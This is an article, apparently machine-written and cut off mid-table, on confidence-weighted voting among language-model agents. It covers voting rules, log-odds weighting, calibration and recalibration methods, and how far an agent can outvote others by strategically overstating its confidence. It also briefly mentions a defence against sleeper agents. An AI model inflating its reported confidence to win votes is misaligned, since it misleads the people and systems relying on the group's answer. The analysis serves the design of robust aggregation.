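# Confidence inflation in confidence-weighted voting among language-model agents

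## What is confidence-weighted voting among language-model agents?

Confidence-weighted voting combines the answers of several language models, or agents, into one answer. Each agent answers the same question and usually reports its confidence that the answer is right. An aggregator, which can be a simple formula or a larger program, gives each agent's vote a weight, adds up the weights behind each answer and returns the answer with the largest total. Plain majority voting is the case where every weight is 1.

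Confidence-weighted voting is appealing because agents differ in ability, and even a weak agent sometimes knows the answer. A majority vote ignores both facts. But when an agent's weight depends on the confidence it reports, the agent can make its answer more likely to win by reporting more confidence than it has. This is called confidence inflation, or overclaiming. How much it matters depends on the voting rule, on whether language models actually overclaim when it is to their advantage, and on whether weights from another source would work as well.

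### One round of voting

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, tested one of the simplest forms of confidence-weighted voting. They drew 16 answers to each question from one small model, gpt-4.1-nano. In one variant, the model labelled each answer "very confident", "moderately confident" or "uncertain", and the program turned the labels into weights of 3, 2 and 1. In another, the model gave each answer a score from 0 to 10, which served directly as the weight. If nine samples answer A with a score of 5 each and seven answer B with a score of 8 each, A gets 45 points and B gets 56, so B wins even though most samples chose A. The arithmetic is the same when the answers come from different agents instead of repeated samples of one model.

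In many systems, the agents discuss the question before they vote. In an early example, *RECONCILE* (Chen, Saha and Bansal, 2023), ChatGPT, Bard and Claude 2 held a "round table" discussion of up to three rounds. Each agent gave an answer, an explanation and a confidence between 0.0 and 1.0, which the other agents read in the next round. An agent that reports high confidence can therefore affect the result both by swaying the other agents and by increasing the weight of its own vote.

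### Where the weights come from

The most common source of confidence values is a score the agent states, since any model that can write can produce one. In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), each agent attaches a whole number to its answer, from 0 (unsure) to 10 (totally confident).

An agent can also state a probability for every possible answer, which conveys more than a single confidence score. For example, it can show that the agent considers two answers about equally likely and rules out a third. In *From Debate to Decision* (2026), each agent writes out probabilities for all the options, which must sum to 1. The system asks for them in text because many commercial models do not expose the probabilities they compute internally. A program then clips and rescales the numbers, or substitutes equal probabilities if it cannot read the reply (0.77% of cases).

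Weights can also be based on an agent's track record. Yao, Dong and colleagues (2025) do this in *Roundtable Policy* because self-reported confidence is often inaccurate. A committee of grader models scores each agent's earlier responses from −100 to 100 and attaches an uncertainty to each score. The averages go into a table with one entry per agent and type of task. Another language model then reads the table alongside the new answers and writes the consensus, but no formula sets how much each agent's record counts. *Deliberative Curation* (2026), a protocol for agents that jointly maintain a knowledge base, uses reputation as an explicit voting weight. Every agent starts with the same neutral reputation, and tiers limit the influence of newcomers until they have a history.

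Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *DynaTrust*, multiply the two kinds of weight together. Their system defends teams of agents against sleeper agents, which behave well until a trigger sets off malicious behavior. When one agent sends another a suspicious instruction, a jury of agents judges it. Each juror j supplies an estimate of the risk, which the system converts into a verdict D (1 for harmful, 0 for harmless), and a confidence C between 0 and 1. The juror's weight is

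w_j = T_j × C_j

where T is the juror's current trust score, also between 0 and 1. The risk score of the instruction is the weighted share of the jury that voted "harmful", Σ D_j w_j / Σ w_j, apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A juror with trust 0.9 and confidence 0.5 carries a weight of 0.45.

Trust in this scheme equals α/(α+β), where α is the accumulated evidence of safe behavior and β is the accumulated evidence of unsafe behavior. An unsafe action adds far more to β than a safe one adds to α, so agents gain trust slowly and lose it fast. The update does not check whether a juror's stated confidence was accurate, so the confidence factor remains whatever the juror reports.

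### Four voting rules

The aggregator needs a rule for combining the agents' confidences, each written c, into a score for each answer. The table applies four common rules to an example in which one agent answers "yes" with confidence 0.9 and two agents answer "no" with confidence 0.6 each. Every sum is over the agents that gave the answer being scored, and n is the number of those agents.

| Rule | Score of an answer | "Yes" (0.9) | "No" (0.6, 0.6) | Winner |
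|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of confidences | Σ c | 0.9 | 1.2 | No |
| Highest single confidence | max c | 0.9 | 0.6 | Yes |
| Highest mean confidence | (1/n) Σ c | 0.9 | 0.6 | Yes |
| Log-odds weights | Σ log(c/(1−c)) | 2.20 | 0.81 | Yes |

Zhang and colleagues used the sum, which is the closest of these rules to a headcount. Two moderately confident agents beat one highly confident agent, because no single vote can count for more than 1. The highest-single-confidence rule, which Chen and colleagues tried as an alternative, picks the most confident agent's answer however many agents disagree. The mean also ignores the number of agents behind each answer, though less obviously, so one agent at 0.9 defeats ten agents who agree on another answer at 0.85. *Stance Entropy and Judge Evaluation in Multi-Agent Debates* (2026) includes a version of the mean that averages over all agents and all rounds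 of a debate and breaks ties at random.

The log-odds rule looks arbitrary next to the others. It is the only one of the four with a proof behind it.

### Why log-odds weights are optimal

The proof that weighted voting can be optimal predates language models. Nitzan and Paroush, in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982), looked for the best decision rule for people with identical objectives and unequal abilities. Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, state the result for questions with two possible answers that are equally likely beforehand. If voters choose independently, the rule most likely to give the right answer is a weighted majority in which a voter with accuracy p has a weight proportional to log(p/(1−p)).

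*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) sets out the reasoning for groups of language models. An agent that is right with probability p answers "yes" with probability p if the true answer is "yes", and with probability 1−p if the true answer is "no". Its "yes" therefore multiplies the odds in favor of "yes" by p/(1−p), and its "no" divides them by the same factor. Because the agents are independent, their factors multiply. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, to which each agent contributes its log-odds weight, with a plus sign for "yes" and a minus sign for "no". A positive total means that "yes" is the more probable answer, and no rule with the same information can do better than always picking the more probable answer. Statisticians call this procedure naive Bayes, and *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013) notes that it also follows from the Neyman-Pearson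 lemma, a basic theorem about choosing between two hypotheses.

If the numbers in the table are known accuracies, the agent with accuracy 0.9 has weight log(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 in natural logarithms. The two agents with accuracy 0.6 each have weight log(0.6/0.4) = 0.405, or 0.81 together, so the weighted vote is "yes". Calculating the probabilities directly gives the same answer. This pattern of answers has probability 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144 if "yes" is true and 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036 if "no" is true. "Yes" is therefore four times as likely, and a majority vote would be wrong in 80% of such cases. Six agents with accuracy 0.6 would all have to agree to outweigh the one with accuracy 0.9.

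This does not make weak agents useless. Shapley and Grofman consider five voters with accuracies 0.9, 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6. The best single voter is right 90% of the time and a plain majority 87.7%, but the optimal weights bring the group to 92.7%. In effect the two strong voters decide when they agree, and the three weak ones break the tie when they do not. (The paper prints the weights as 0.9542 and 0.1761, which are base-10 logarithms. The base makes no difference to who wins.)

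Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, extend the result to language models that choose among K options. If an agent's mistakes are spread evenly across the wrong options, its optimal weight is log((K−1)p/(1−p)), which is the ordinary log-odds weight when K = 2. With four options the dispute above becomes much closer, 3.30 against 3.01, because two agents who err independently rarely choose the same wrong answer, so their agreement is better evidence. When all agents are equally accurate, their weights are equal and plain majority voting is optimal. An agent that does worse than chance gets a negative weight. Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues (2026), in *A Jury, Not an Electorate*, allow negative weights in their system, so a vote from such an agent counts against the answer it names. They also keep every accuracy estimate between 0.02 and 0.98, since the log-odds of certainty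 is infinite.

The theorem holds under conditions that groups of language models may not meet. Independence is the most doubtful condition, because models with similar training are likely to make the same mistakes. Rozza and colleagues test a variant of their method that includes a "lure", a wrong answer that attracts several models at once. Shapley and Grofman illustrate the problem with an extreme case in which one of three voters is certain to be wrong, nobody knows which, and each of the others is usually right. If all three agree, they must all be wrong, but weighted majority voting cannot take that into account.

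For confidence inflation, the more important condition is that the accuracies are known. A scheme that takes c from the agent's own report replaces a known accuracy with a claimed one. Researchers first did this with people. In an example from *Group Decisions based on Confidence Weighted Majority Voting* (2020), one juror votes "not guilty" with a weight of 1.15, which corresponds to about 76% confidence, and two vote "guilty" with weights of 0.04 each, barely better than a coin toss. The confident juror outweighs the other two, which is the right result if the 76% is accurate. Asking for confidence has an advantage over using a track record, because a report can vary from question to question, whereas a track record is an average over many. But Nitzan and Paroush were writing about groups with a common goal, so their setting excludes an agent that cares more about winning than about the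 group being right.

### ReConcile's weighting function

Chen and colleagues did not trust the raw numbers either, though honest overconfidence was their worry, not strategy. Language models tend to give uniformly high scores, so that a good answer and a mediocre one receive almost the same weight. ReConcile passes each score through a fixed step function before the vote:

| Stated confidence | Weight |
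|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.9 to below 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 0.8 to below 0.9 | 0.5 |
| above 0.6 to below 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 0.6 or less | 0.1 |

The team's answer is the one with the largest total weight. The step function widens the gaps between high confidence scores. With raw scores, an agent at 0.95 would outweigh an agent at 0.85 by a factor of only 1.12. The function raises that factor to 1.6, close to the 1.7 that log-odds weights would give. Unlike log-odds weights, these weights never exceed 1.0, so a claim of complete certainty has a finite effect.

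Chen and colleagues call this recalibration, but they use the term loosely. Strictly, recalibration maps stated confidence to observed accuracy, which requires questions with known answers. They avoided it for that reason. Instead, they compared a handful of candidate step functions and kept one for all seven of their test sets.

### Calibration and proper scoring rules

An agent is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. For example, 80% of the answers it gives at 80% confidence are right. The usual measure of miscalibration is expected calibration error, which *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems* (2026) describes as a weighted gap between confidence and accuracy. The calculation groups answers into bins by stated confidence, takes the absolute difference between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages these differences, weighting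 each bin by its share of the answers. If an agent gets 45 of 60 answers right at 0.9 confidence and 24 of 40 right at 0.6, the differences are 0.15 and 0, and the expected calibration error is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09.

A low calibration error does not make an agent's confidence useful for voting. An agent that is right 70% of the time and reports 0.7 on every question has an error of zero, but it reports the same confidence for its right and wrong answers. Conversely, Zhang and colleagues find that scores that are far too high can still rank answers in a helpful order.

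A proper scoring rule gives an agent a reason to report its confidence honestly, whereas calibration describes its past reports. Under such a rule, an agent gets the best expected score by reporting its belief, meaning the probability it would give if nothing depended on the report. The best-known example is the Brier score, the squared difference between the reported probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. In this form, lower scores are better.

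Suppose an agent believes its answer is right with probability q and reports r. With probability q it will lose (1−r)², and with probability 1−q it will lose r². Its expected loss is

q(1−r)² + (1−q)r² = q(1−q) + (r−q)²

The first term on the right does not depend on the report. The second is the expected loss added by misreporting, and it is zero only when r = q. An agent whose actual confidence is 0.6 has an expected loss of 0.24 if it reports 0.6, 0.33 if it reports 0.9, and 0.40 if it reports certainty. Small exaggerations add little loss, since reporting 0.65 instead of 0.6 adds just 0.0025.

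Some sensible-looking scores lack this property. If the loss is the plain gap between report and outcome, without the square, the same agent's expected loss is 0.48 when it reports 0.6 and 0.40 when it reports 1.0, so the score rewards exaggeration. The logarithmic score does have the property, and Zhu and colleagues use a version of it as a training reward to teach models calibrated confidence. All of this assumes that the agent acts only to improve its score. If a higher report also wins votes, the agent has to weigh that gain against the (r−q)² it expects to lose. In a system that never scores reports, no such loss offsets the gain.

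### Honest overconfidence and deliberate inflation

An agent might report 0.95 confidence on every question but be right only 70% of the time. It may believe 0.95, in which case its reports are honest but badly calibrated. Or it may believe 0.70, which is accurate, and report 0.95 to give its vote more weight. An aggregator that has only the reports and outcomes will compute an expected calibration error of 0.25 in both cases.

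Honest overconfidence is common, so it should be the first explanation considered when an agent reports too much confidence. Zhang and colleagues measured the confidence of 30 models on eight classification tasks where the reports had no consequences. The average calibration error was 0.191 for base models, which have only learned to predict text, and 0.287 for models further trained to follow instructions. Criticism, approval and irrelevant remarks in the prompt also raised the stated confidence. High or rising confidence is therefore weak evidence that an agent is inflating its reports strategically.

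The distinction matters because the two problems need different fixes. If an agent is consistently right 70% of the time when it reports 0.95 confidence, an aggregator can learn this from past questions and correct for it. That correction may not work on an overclaimer, which reports whatever confidence gains it influence and may change its reports once the correction is applied.

Telling inflation apart from an honest mistake requires knowing what the agent believes. *The Confidence Game* (2026) studies an agent that wants a user to delegate work to it. The experiment uses hypothetical tasks and tells the agent its true chance of being right on each one, so if the agent reports high confidence when that chance is low, it cannot be making an honest mistake about its own ability. Real tasks come with no such figure, so *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), which studies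 reports that affect how a system allocates its resources, compares those reports with a stand-in for the agent's belief and acknowledges that the belief itself is not observable. Any estimate of inflation made this way depends on how closely the stand-in matches the belief.

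## Does confidence weighting beat a plain majority when every agent is honest?

Confidence weighting usually beats a plain majority when every agent is honest, but not by much. In direct comparisons, its effect on accuracy has ranged from a loss of about one percentage point to a gain of about five. A group could end confidence inflation at once by ignoring stated confidence and counting every vote equally, but it would give up a gain of this size.

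The gain from confidence weighting depends on whether right answers come with higher confidence than wrong answers to the same question. When the agents are different models, it also depends on whether a score of 0.9 means the same thing from each, which it usually does not.

### Gains over a majority vote

In 2023, ReConcile compared its weighted vote with a plain majority and with a rule that picks the answer with the highest single confidence, and kept the weighted vote. The agents were chatbots from that year, so the comparison is now mostly of historical interest.

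The 16-sample experiment by Zhang and colleagues is a cleaner test. Across eight classification tasks, a majority vote was right 73.1% of the time, compared with 75.3% when votes were weighted by three verbal labels and 78.3% when they were weighted by scores from 0 to 10. All 16 answers came from the same model, so the gains must have come from differences in its confidence between attempts at the same question, rather than from favoring a more able agent. The numeric scores were far more spread out than the labels (an entropy of 1.69 against 0.44), which gave the vote more differences to use.

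The majority-vote prompt did not ask for confidence, so part of the gain could come from the change of prompt. Removing the confidence question made no difference to accuracy in the larger set of models that Zhang and colleagues studied, but that set did not include gpt-4.1-nano.

Tian, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, found no gain from confidence weighting. They had several language models judge 350 pairs of answers, each with one correct answer and one subtly wrong one. Majority voting and confidence-weighted voting both picked the correct answer in 80.00% of pairs. A variant that also used the entropy of the judges' confidence reached 81.71%, or six more pairs.

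A tie like this is unsurprising when most judges report confidence near the top of the scale, as many of these did. If seven judges split four to three and the minority each report 0.95, the minority wins only if the other four average less than about 0.71. Judges who all report between 0.85 and 1.0 will almost always reproduce the majority result. The judges' written explanations held more information than their scores. When Tian and colleagues had another language model combine the judgments and explanations, accuracy rose to 86.29% with the best combining model but fell to 49.71% with the worst.

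Confidence can also help during a debate, before the vote. Zhu and colleagues had five copies of one model debate for five rounds, reading each other's answers and confidence scores. In their mathematical model of ordinary debate, a round does not change an agent's belief in the right answer on average, so debating first does not improve on voting alone. But if more confident answers are more often right, and agents give them more weight when revising, belief drifts toward the right answer.

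The experiments agree, but the effects are modest. Averaged over six benchmarks, debate with confidence beat a majority vote by 1.25 points for Qwen-2.5-7B and by 2.5 points for Llama-3.1-8B. But Zhu and colleagues had trained the debating agents to state and use calibrated confidence, while the majority vote appears to come from untrained models. A fairer comparison is with agents that they trained to combine answers without any reward for confidence. When both groups started from equally diverse answers, confidence added 2.0 points for Qwen and 0.9 for Llama.

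### Why average calibration is not enough

A vote compares answers to one question, while calibration error is an average over many questions. So even if a model is well calibrated and its confidence varies from question to question, that confidence may not help a vote choose between answers to the same question.

A hypothetical model reports 0.95 confidence on easy questions and 0.4 on hard ones, and is right at those rates. On one hard question it gives 16 answers, nine for A and seven for B, all at 0.4. A wins by 3.6 to 2.8, as it would in a plain majority vote. A second model reports 1.0 whenever it is right and 0.7 whenever it is wrong. It is badly calibrated, since its answers at 0.7 are never right. But if its answers split the same way and B is correct, B wins by 7.0 to 6.3.

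Confidence weighting helps only if right answers tend to come with higher confidence than wrong answers to the same question. In *MARGIN*, Armstrong (2026) tested this for 18 models that wrote code by comparing right and wrong responses to the same task and counting how often the right one came with higher confidence. Chance would give 50%. The models' stated confidence scored 46.5%, 49.9% and 42.4% on three benchmarks, so trusting the more confident model was no better than chance, and on the hardest benchmark it was worse.

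### Training for better confidence

Training might improve poor confidence scores. In *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning*, Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026) trained the same 7-billion-parameter reasoning model in several ways. They then sampled many solutions per problem and compared majority voting with confidence-weighted voting. The table gives average accuracy across benchmarks for three of the training methods.

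| Training method | What it rewards | Majority | Weighted | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | A correct final answer | 0.719 | 0.723 | +0.004 |
| RLCR | A correct final answer, minus a Brier penalty on stated confidence | 0.683 | 0.675 | −0.008 |
| RLCM | A correct final answer, plus a confidence gap between good and bad points in the reasoning | 0.733 | 0.748 | +0.015 |

Wang and colleagues' method, RLCM, interrupts the model at several points in its reasoning and makes it answer immediately, several times at each one. A point counts as good if at least half of these forced answers are right. A small network, called a probe, estimates the model's chance of success from its internal state. The extra reward is the probe's average confidence at the good points minus its average at the bad ones. This trains ranking directly, because the reward depends on the gap between the averages and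 not on whether either matches the true success rate.

RLCR instead subtracts a multiple of the Brier score from the reward. Although this favors honest reports, RLCR produced the only model that confidence weighting made worse. Its average calibration error on five mathematics benchmarks was 0.189, compared with 0.130 for GRPO and 0.091 for RLCM, so the figures do not support the explanation that the Brier penalty taught calibration at the expense of ranking. Honest reporting is optimal under a proper scoring rule such as the Brier score, but a training run may never reach that optimum.

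The models also produced their confidence scores differently. RLCR's model wrote its score as text, and its scores covered a narrow range, which leaves few differences for a vote to use. The other two models' scores came from probes. When Wang and colleagues gave each variant the same probe, the Brier penalty worked much better when applied throughout the reasoning than when applied to the final answer alone. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, this change lowered calibration error from 0.224 to 0.064, close to RLCM's 0.061. On the 2025 AIME, RLCM's lead was clearer, at 0.123 against 0.171.

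Even RLCM's gain is small compared with the gain from majority voting. A single answer from that model was right 62.7% of the time. Majority voting added 10.6 points, and weighting the votes by confidence added another 1.5.

### Honest agents on different scales

Confidence scores for samples from one model are on the same scale, but different models can be overconfident by different amounts. Weighting votes by raw confidence then gives too much weight to the more overconfident agents, even though no agent is trying to gain influence.

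*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) compared predicted and true success rates for three models on 100 demanding software tasks. One agent wrote a patch, and a second agent built on the same model reviewed it and estimated the chance that it worked. The GPT-5.2-Codex reviewers predicted 73% success on average, but the true rate was 35%. Claude Opus 4.5 predicted 61% against a true 27%, and Gemini 3 Pro predicted 77% against a true 22%. If these averages served as voting weights, Gemini would have the most influence despite having the lowest success rate.

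Rescaling can correct an agent's average confidence. When Kaddour and colleagues fitted a curve from GPT's predicted success to its observed success, the calibration error fell from 0.42 to 0.01. But the curve leaves the order of the predictions unchanged, so it cannot make them better at separating successful patches from failures. A randomly chosen successful patch had a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure only 58% of the time, barely better than chance. An aggregator can use the rescaled estimates to decide how far to trust GPT relative to Claude, but not to identify which of GPT's patches work.

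Improving the ranking requires new information. Asking the reviewers to look for bugs instead of checking correctness raised the same figure from 55% to 64% for Claude and from 51% to 57% for Gemini, though 100 tasks are too few to establish either improvement. For GPT, the change lowered every estimate by about the same amount and did not improve the ranking.

### How recalibration can reverse a vote

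For example, three honest agents with poor self-knowledge might vote on a yes-or-no question. The first has an accuracy of 0.9 but reports a confidence of 0.6, and it votes "yes". The other two have an accuracy of 0.6 but report 0.9, and they vote "no". Recalibration based on their past results changes the first agent's 0.6 to 0.9 and the others' 0.9 to 0.6.

| Weights | "Yes" | "No" | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
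| Stated confidence, summed | 0.6 | 1.8 | No |
| Stated confidence, log-odds | 0.41 | 4.39 | No |
| Recalibrated confidence, summed | 0.9 | 1.2 | No |
| Recalibrated confidence, log-odds | 2.20 | 0.81 | Yes |

As in the earlier example with the same accuracies, "yes" is four times as likely to be right as "no" if the agents err independently. Log-odds weights based on the raw reports imply that "no" is 54 times as likely as "yes". Recalibrating the reports changes the result to "yes", but only if the aggregator uses log-odds weights instead of a simple sum.

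### MARGIN: a running correction

Armstrong designed MARGIN for groups whose tasks change over time, so it keeps learning as results come in. It works as follows:

1. MARGIN divides the confidence scale into three equal bands. For each model and band it keeps two running averages, the share of answers that were right (a) and the confidence the model stated (c). Both start at the middle of the band, so there is no correction at first.
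2. When a model answers, MARGIN multiplies its stated confidence by a/c. If the model has been right 60% of the time in a band where its average confidence was 0.9, the factor is 0.67, and a new report of 0.9 becomes 0.6.
3. If the model has given few answers in that band, MARGIN blends the factor with one based on all the model's answers. After n answers in a band, the band's own factor has a share of n/(n+100).
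4. MARGIN caps the corrected confidence at 1 and adds up the corrected confidences behind each answer.
5. Once tests show which answers were right, each average moves 4% of the way toward its newest value. This gives MARGIN an effective memory of about 25 answers per band.

The 4% step is the same after right and wrong answers because a larger step after mistakes would bias the estimate downward. Armstrong's formula implies that if the average moved twice as fast after a mistake, an agent with an accuracy of 60% would settle at an average of 43%. The trust scores in DynaTrust fall faster than they rise, so they have the same bias if an aggregator treats them as accuracies.

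Armstrong tested MARGIN on 18 models, starting without any history. In the table, "ranking" is how often the right response had higher confidence when a right response was paired with a wrong one, and "accuracy" is the share of tasks on which the group chose a working program.

| Benchmark | Ranking, raw | Ranking, MARGIN | Accuracy, raw | Accuracy, MARGIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 46.5% | 81.7% | 94.5% | 95.3% |
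| MBPP | 49.9% | 81.3% | 87.9% | 92.3% |
| BigCodeBench | 42.4% | 63.4% | 13.9% | 27.9% |

The improvement in ranking is large because most of the problem came from differences between models. On BigCodeBench, models with higher average confidence tended to have lower success rates (a correlation of −0.69), and correcting each model separately can undo that. The gain in accuracy on HumanEval is too small to distinguish from chance.

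For these accuracy figures, two programs counted as the same answer only if their code matched almost exactly, so votes rarely accumulated. With raw confidence, the leading answers tied on 60% to 79% of tasks, and a fixed order of models broke the ties. With random tie-breaking, MARGIN's advantage would be between 9 and 13 points on all three benchmarks. The figures also compare MARGIN with raw confidence weighting, not with a majority vote or the best single model. They show that recalibration can repair a bad weighting scheme, but not that the repaired scheme beats a majority vote. MARGIN would still get the three-agent example wrong because it sums corrected confidences.

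MARGIN does best when the tasks change. After learning on HumanEval and moving to the much harder BigCodeBench, it had a calibration error of 13.0 points, compared with 15.3 for the best of five rival methods. Its short memory seems to be important, because the error rose to 47 points when Armstrong slowed the updates to give it a memory of about 200 answers. But when the methods started on BigCodeBench with no history, four of the five rivals had errors roughly 4 to 9 points lower than MARGIN's. One of the four ignored stated confidence and used each model's recent success rate instead.

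MARGIN fails more seriously when feedback is incomplete. It normally receives feedback on whether every model's answer was right. Armstrong also tried updating it only for the model with the highest corrected confidence, as might happen if a company tests only the program it intends to use. In the move from HumanEval to BigCodeBench, this raised the calibration error from 13.0 to 46.5 points, because MARGIN could not update its records for models it seldom chose. None of these tests included agents that change their reports in response to the correction.

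### Weighted Stream Voting: learned weights on log-odds

*Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems* describes a method in which confidences are recalibrated in advance and their log-odds are then used for voting. Two agents answer a question separately, read each other's reasoning and answer again. This produces four "streams", each with an answer and a confidence.

The method first corrects each model's confidence with a curve fitted to questions with known answers. If p is the raw confidence, the corrected log-odds are

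a·log(p) − b·log(1−p) + c

With a = b = 1 and c = 0, the confidence does not change. An agent that reports 0.9 but is right 60% of the time could be corrected with c = −1.79, which lowers its log-odds from 2.20 to 0.41, the log-odds of 0.6. Adjusting a and b allows the correction to differ between high and low scores.

Next, the method learns a weight w for each stream from other questions with known answers. A stream that adds little, such as the second answer of an agent that is easily talked out of correct answers, can get a weight near zero. Each answer's score is the sum of w·log(p/(1−p)) over the streams that gave it, and the answer with the highest score wins. With equal weights, this is the same calculation that gives the correct answer in the three-agent example.

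The experiments covered 30 pairs of open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. Two agents that disagree have no majority, so the baseline was the better agent of each pair, chosen on validation data. With self-reported confidence, Weighted Stream Voting improved the F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy, by 3.8 points on college-level MMLU questions, 2.0 on hate-speech detection and 1.3 on yes-or-no reading questions. F1 rose by 0.4 points on VAST and fell by 0.9 on EZStance, two tests of identifying whether a text supports or opposes a topic. Ordinary debate gained 4.4 points on MMLU but lost between 3 and 8 points on each of the other tests.

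The group's final confidence also had a weakness on the stance tests, VAST and EZStance. The experiment gradually removed the least confident answers and measured the accuracy of the rest. By this measure, Weighted Stream Voting was 12.5 points better than the single agent on MMLU but about 2.5 points worse on both stance tests, where the right label is more open to interpretation.

The final confidence was also poorly calibrated, with an error of about 0.23 on both stance tests, even though every input had been corrected. Adding log-odds treats the streams as independent evidence, but an agent's second answer depends on its first and on what the other agent wrote. In the same experiments, the median estimated discount for a related method multiplied the combined evidence by 0.65. A uniform discount like this makes the group less certain without changing which answer wins.

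Uneven dependence among agents can change which answer wins. Suppose three near-identical agents, each with an accuracy of 0.7, vote against a different agent with an accuracy of 0.85. The three win because their log-odds add up to 2.54 against 1.73, although together they provide little more information than one alone. Recalibrating each agent separately cannot correct this, because each of the three is already right 70% of the time, as its weight assumes.

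## How much influence can an agent gain by claiming certainty?

An agent that claims certainty can outvote one opponent or any number of them, depending on the voting rule. Log-odds weighting makes the best use of honest confidence, but it is also very vulnerable to false confidence. Under this rule, a claim of 99% outweighs eleven opponents who each report 60%. Capping the weights limits the damage, but also limits the influence of genuine experts. An agent has a reason to overclaim if it wants its own answer to win, but usually not if it only wants the group to be right.

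### The gain under each rule

One way to measure the gain is to count how many opponents an agent can outweigh by inflating its reported confidence. Suppose an agent is 60% sure of its answer to a yes-or-no question, and all the other agents give the opposite answer. If it reports 0.6, it cannot outweigh one opponent who also reports 0.6, because ties do not count as wins. The table shows how many opponents it can outweigh with inflated reports.

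| Rule | Claim | Opponents at 0.6 | Opponents at 0.8 | Opponents at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain majority | Any | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum of confidences | 1.0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ReConcile's step function | 1.0 | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| Log-odds weights | 0.99 | 11 | 3 | 2 |
| Log-odds weights | 0.999 | 17 | 4 | 3 |
| Log-odds weights | 1.0 | Any number | Any number | Any number |
| Highest single or mean confidence | 1.0 | Any number | Any number | Any number |

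For the sum, the step function and log-odds, dividing the claimant's weight by one opponent's weight gives the number of such opponents the claim is worth. Under log-odds, a claim of 0.99 has a weight of 4.60 and a report of 0.6 has a weight of 0.405, so the claim is worth 11.3 such reports.

Summing confidence is the safest of the confidence-weighted rules because two opponents who agree and each report more than 0.5 always outvote one agent claiming 1.0. This protection weakens when a question has many options and honest confidence is lower. For example, three opponents who each report 0.3 total only 0.9, so they would lose to a single claim of 1.0.

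It also weakens if agents report a probability for every option and the aggregator adds them up. An agent that gives "no" 0.6 and "yes" 0.4 favors "no" by only 0.2, so an agent that gives "yes" 1.0 outweighs four such agents. *Are Condorcet and minimax voting systems the best?* (2018) gives an extreme example from elections in which voters score each candidate from 0 to 100. If 98 voters score A one point above B, and one voter gives B 100 and A 0, B wins by two points.

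The step function that Chen and colleagues use in ReConcile gives agents more influence for overclaiming than a plain sum of confidences does. Raising stated confidence from 0.6 to 1.0 multiplies an agent's weight by 10, compared with 1.67 under the sum. ReConcile has three agents, so an agent that claims 1.0 faces at most two opponents. It outvotes them even if they report 0.95 and 0.6, because their weights of 0.8 and 0.1 add up to less than its weight of 1.0.

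Chen and colleagues tried four other sets of weights. One gave reports of 0.6 or less a weight of 0.3, so a claim of certainty could outweigh only three of them. Another gave such reports a weight of zero, so a claim of certainty could outweigh any number of them. Yet accuracy across all five sets ranged only from 77% to 79% on one benchmark and from 82% to 85% on another. Accuracy with honest agents is therefore a poor guide to how easily an overclaimer can exploit a set of weights.

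Log-odds weights have no upper limit, but they grow slowly. Each extra nine in the claimed confidence (0.99, 0.999, 0.9999) adds about 2.3 to the weight, enough to outweigh five or six more opponents who report 0.6. A high claim gains less influence on questions with more options. The version of the rule for K options adds log(K−1) to every agent's weight, and Rozza and colleagues point out that adding the same amount to every weight mixes an equal-weight vote into the weighted one. With four options, a claim of 0.99 has a weight of 5.69 and a report of 0.6 has a weight of 1.50. The claim then outweighs three opponents instead of eleven, if the opponents all choose the same answer.

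Under the highest-confidence and highest-mean rules, an overclaimer needs to report only slightly more confidence than the others, not 1.0. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, use a rule of this kind to protect groups that contain faulty agents. Each agent first adopts the answer of any connected agent that reports higher confidence. The answer with the highest mean confidence then wins, and the number of supporters only breaks ties.

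In one test, six of seven agents were faulty and every agent could see the others' answers. With self-reported confidence, the agents' average accuracy on ten math problems rose from 70% to 90%. But a rule that lets one good agent override six faulty ones also works for an agent that overstates its confidence. If six honest agents report 0.95 and the seventh claims 1.0, all six switch to the seventh's answer before the vote begins.

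### Why the best rule is so exposed

An honest report of 0.99 deserves the large influence that log-odds weighting gives it. If the agents err independently, that report multiplies the odds of its answer by 99, while eleven opposing reports of 0.6 together multiply the odds of theirs by 1.5¹¹, or about 86.5. An aggregator that sided with the eleven would be wrong more often than right. A group can benefit from strong evidence held by one agent only if one agent's report can change the result. However, a false report of 0.99 gets the same influence as an honest one, because the aggregator receives the same number in both cases.

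When Chen and colleagues tested ReConcile on StrategyQA, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions, the rule most exposed to inflated confidence was also the least accurate. Following the most confident agent gave 74.7% accuracy, compared with 77.1% for a plain majority vote and 79.0% for ReConcile's weighted vote.

### What a cap on weights buys and costs

An aggregator can limit the gain from overclaiming by capping reports before it converts them to weights. A cap of 0.9 limits each agent's log-odds weight to 2.20, which is enough to outweigh five opponents reporting 0.6. A cap of 0.98, the limit that Rozza and colleagues place on their accuracy estimates, would let one agent outweigh nine such opponents.

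The cap also reduces the influence of a real expert. If an agent that is right 99% of the time disagrees with six agents that are each right 60% of the time, the six win the vote when confidence is capped at 0.9, even though the expert is right in about 90% of such cases.

How much this matters depends on how often such cases arise. In this example, twelve agents answer a yes-or-no question independently. Eleven have an accuracy of 0.6 and report it honestly, and the twelfth claims 0.99. The table shows how often the group is right if that claim is true and if the twelfth agent's accuracy is also 0.6. Ties are broken at random.

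| Rule | Claim is true | Claim is false |
|---|---|---|
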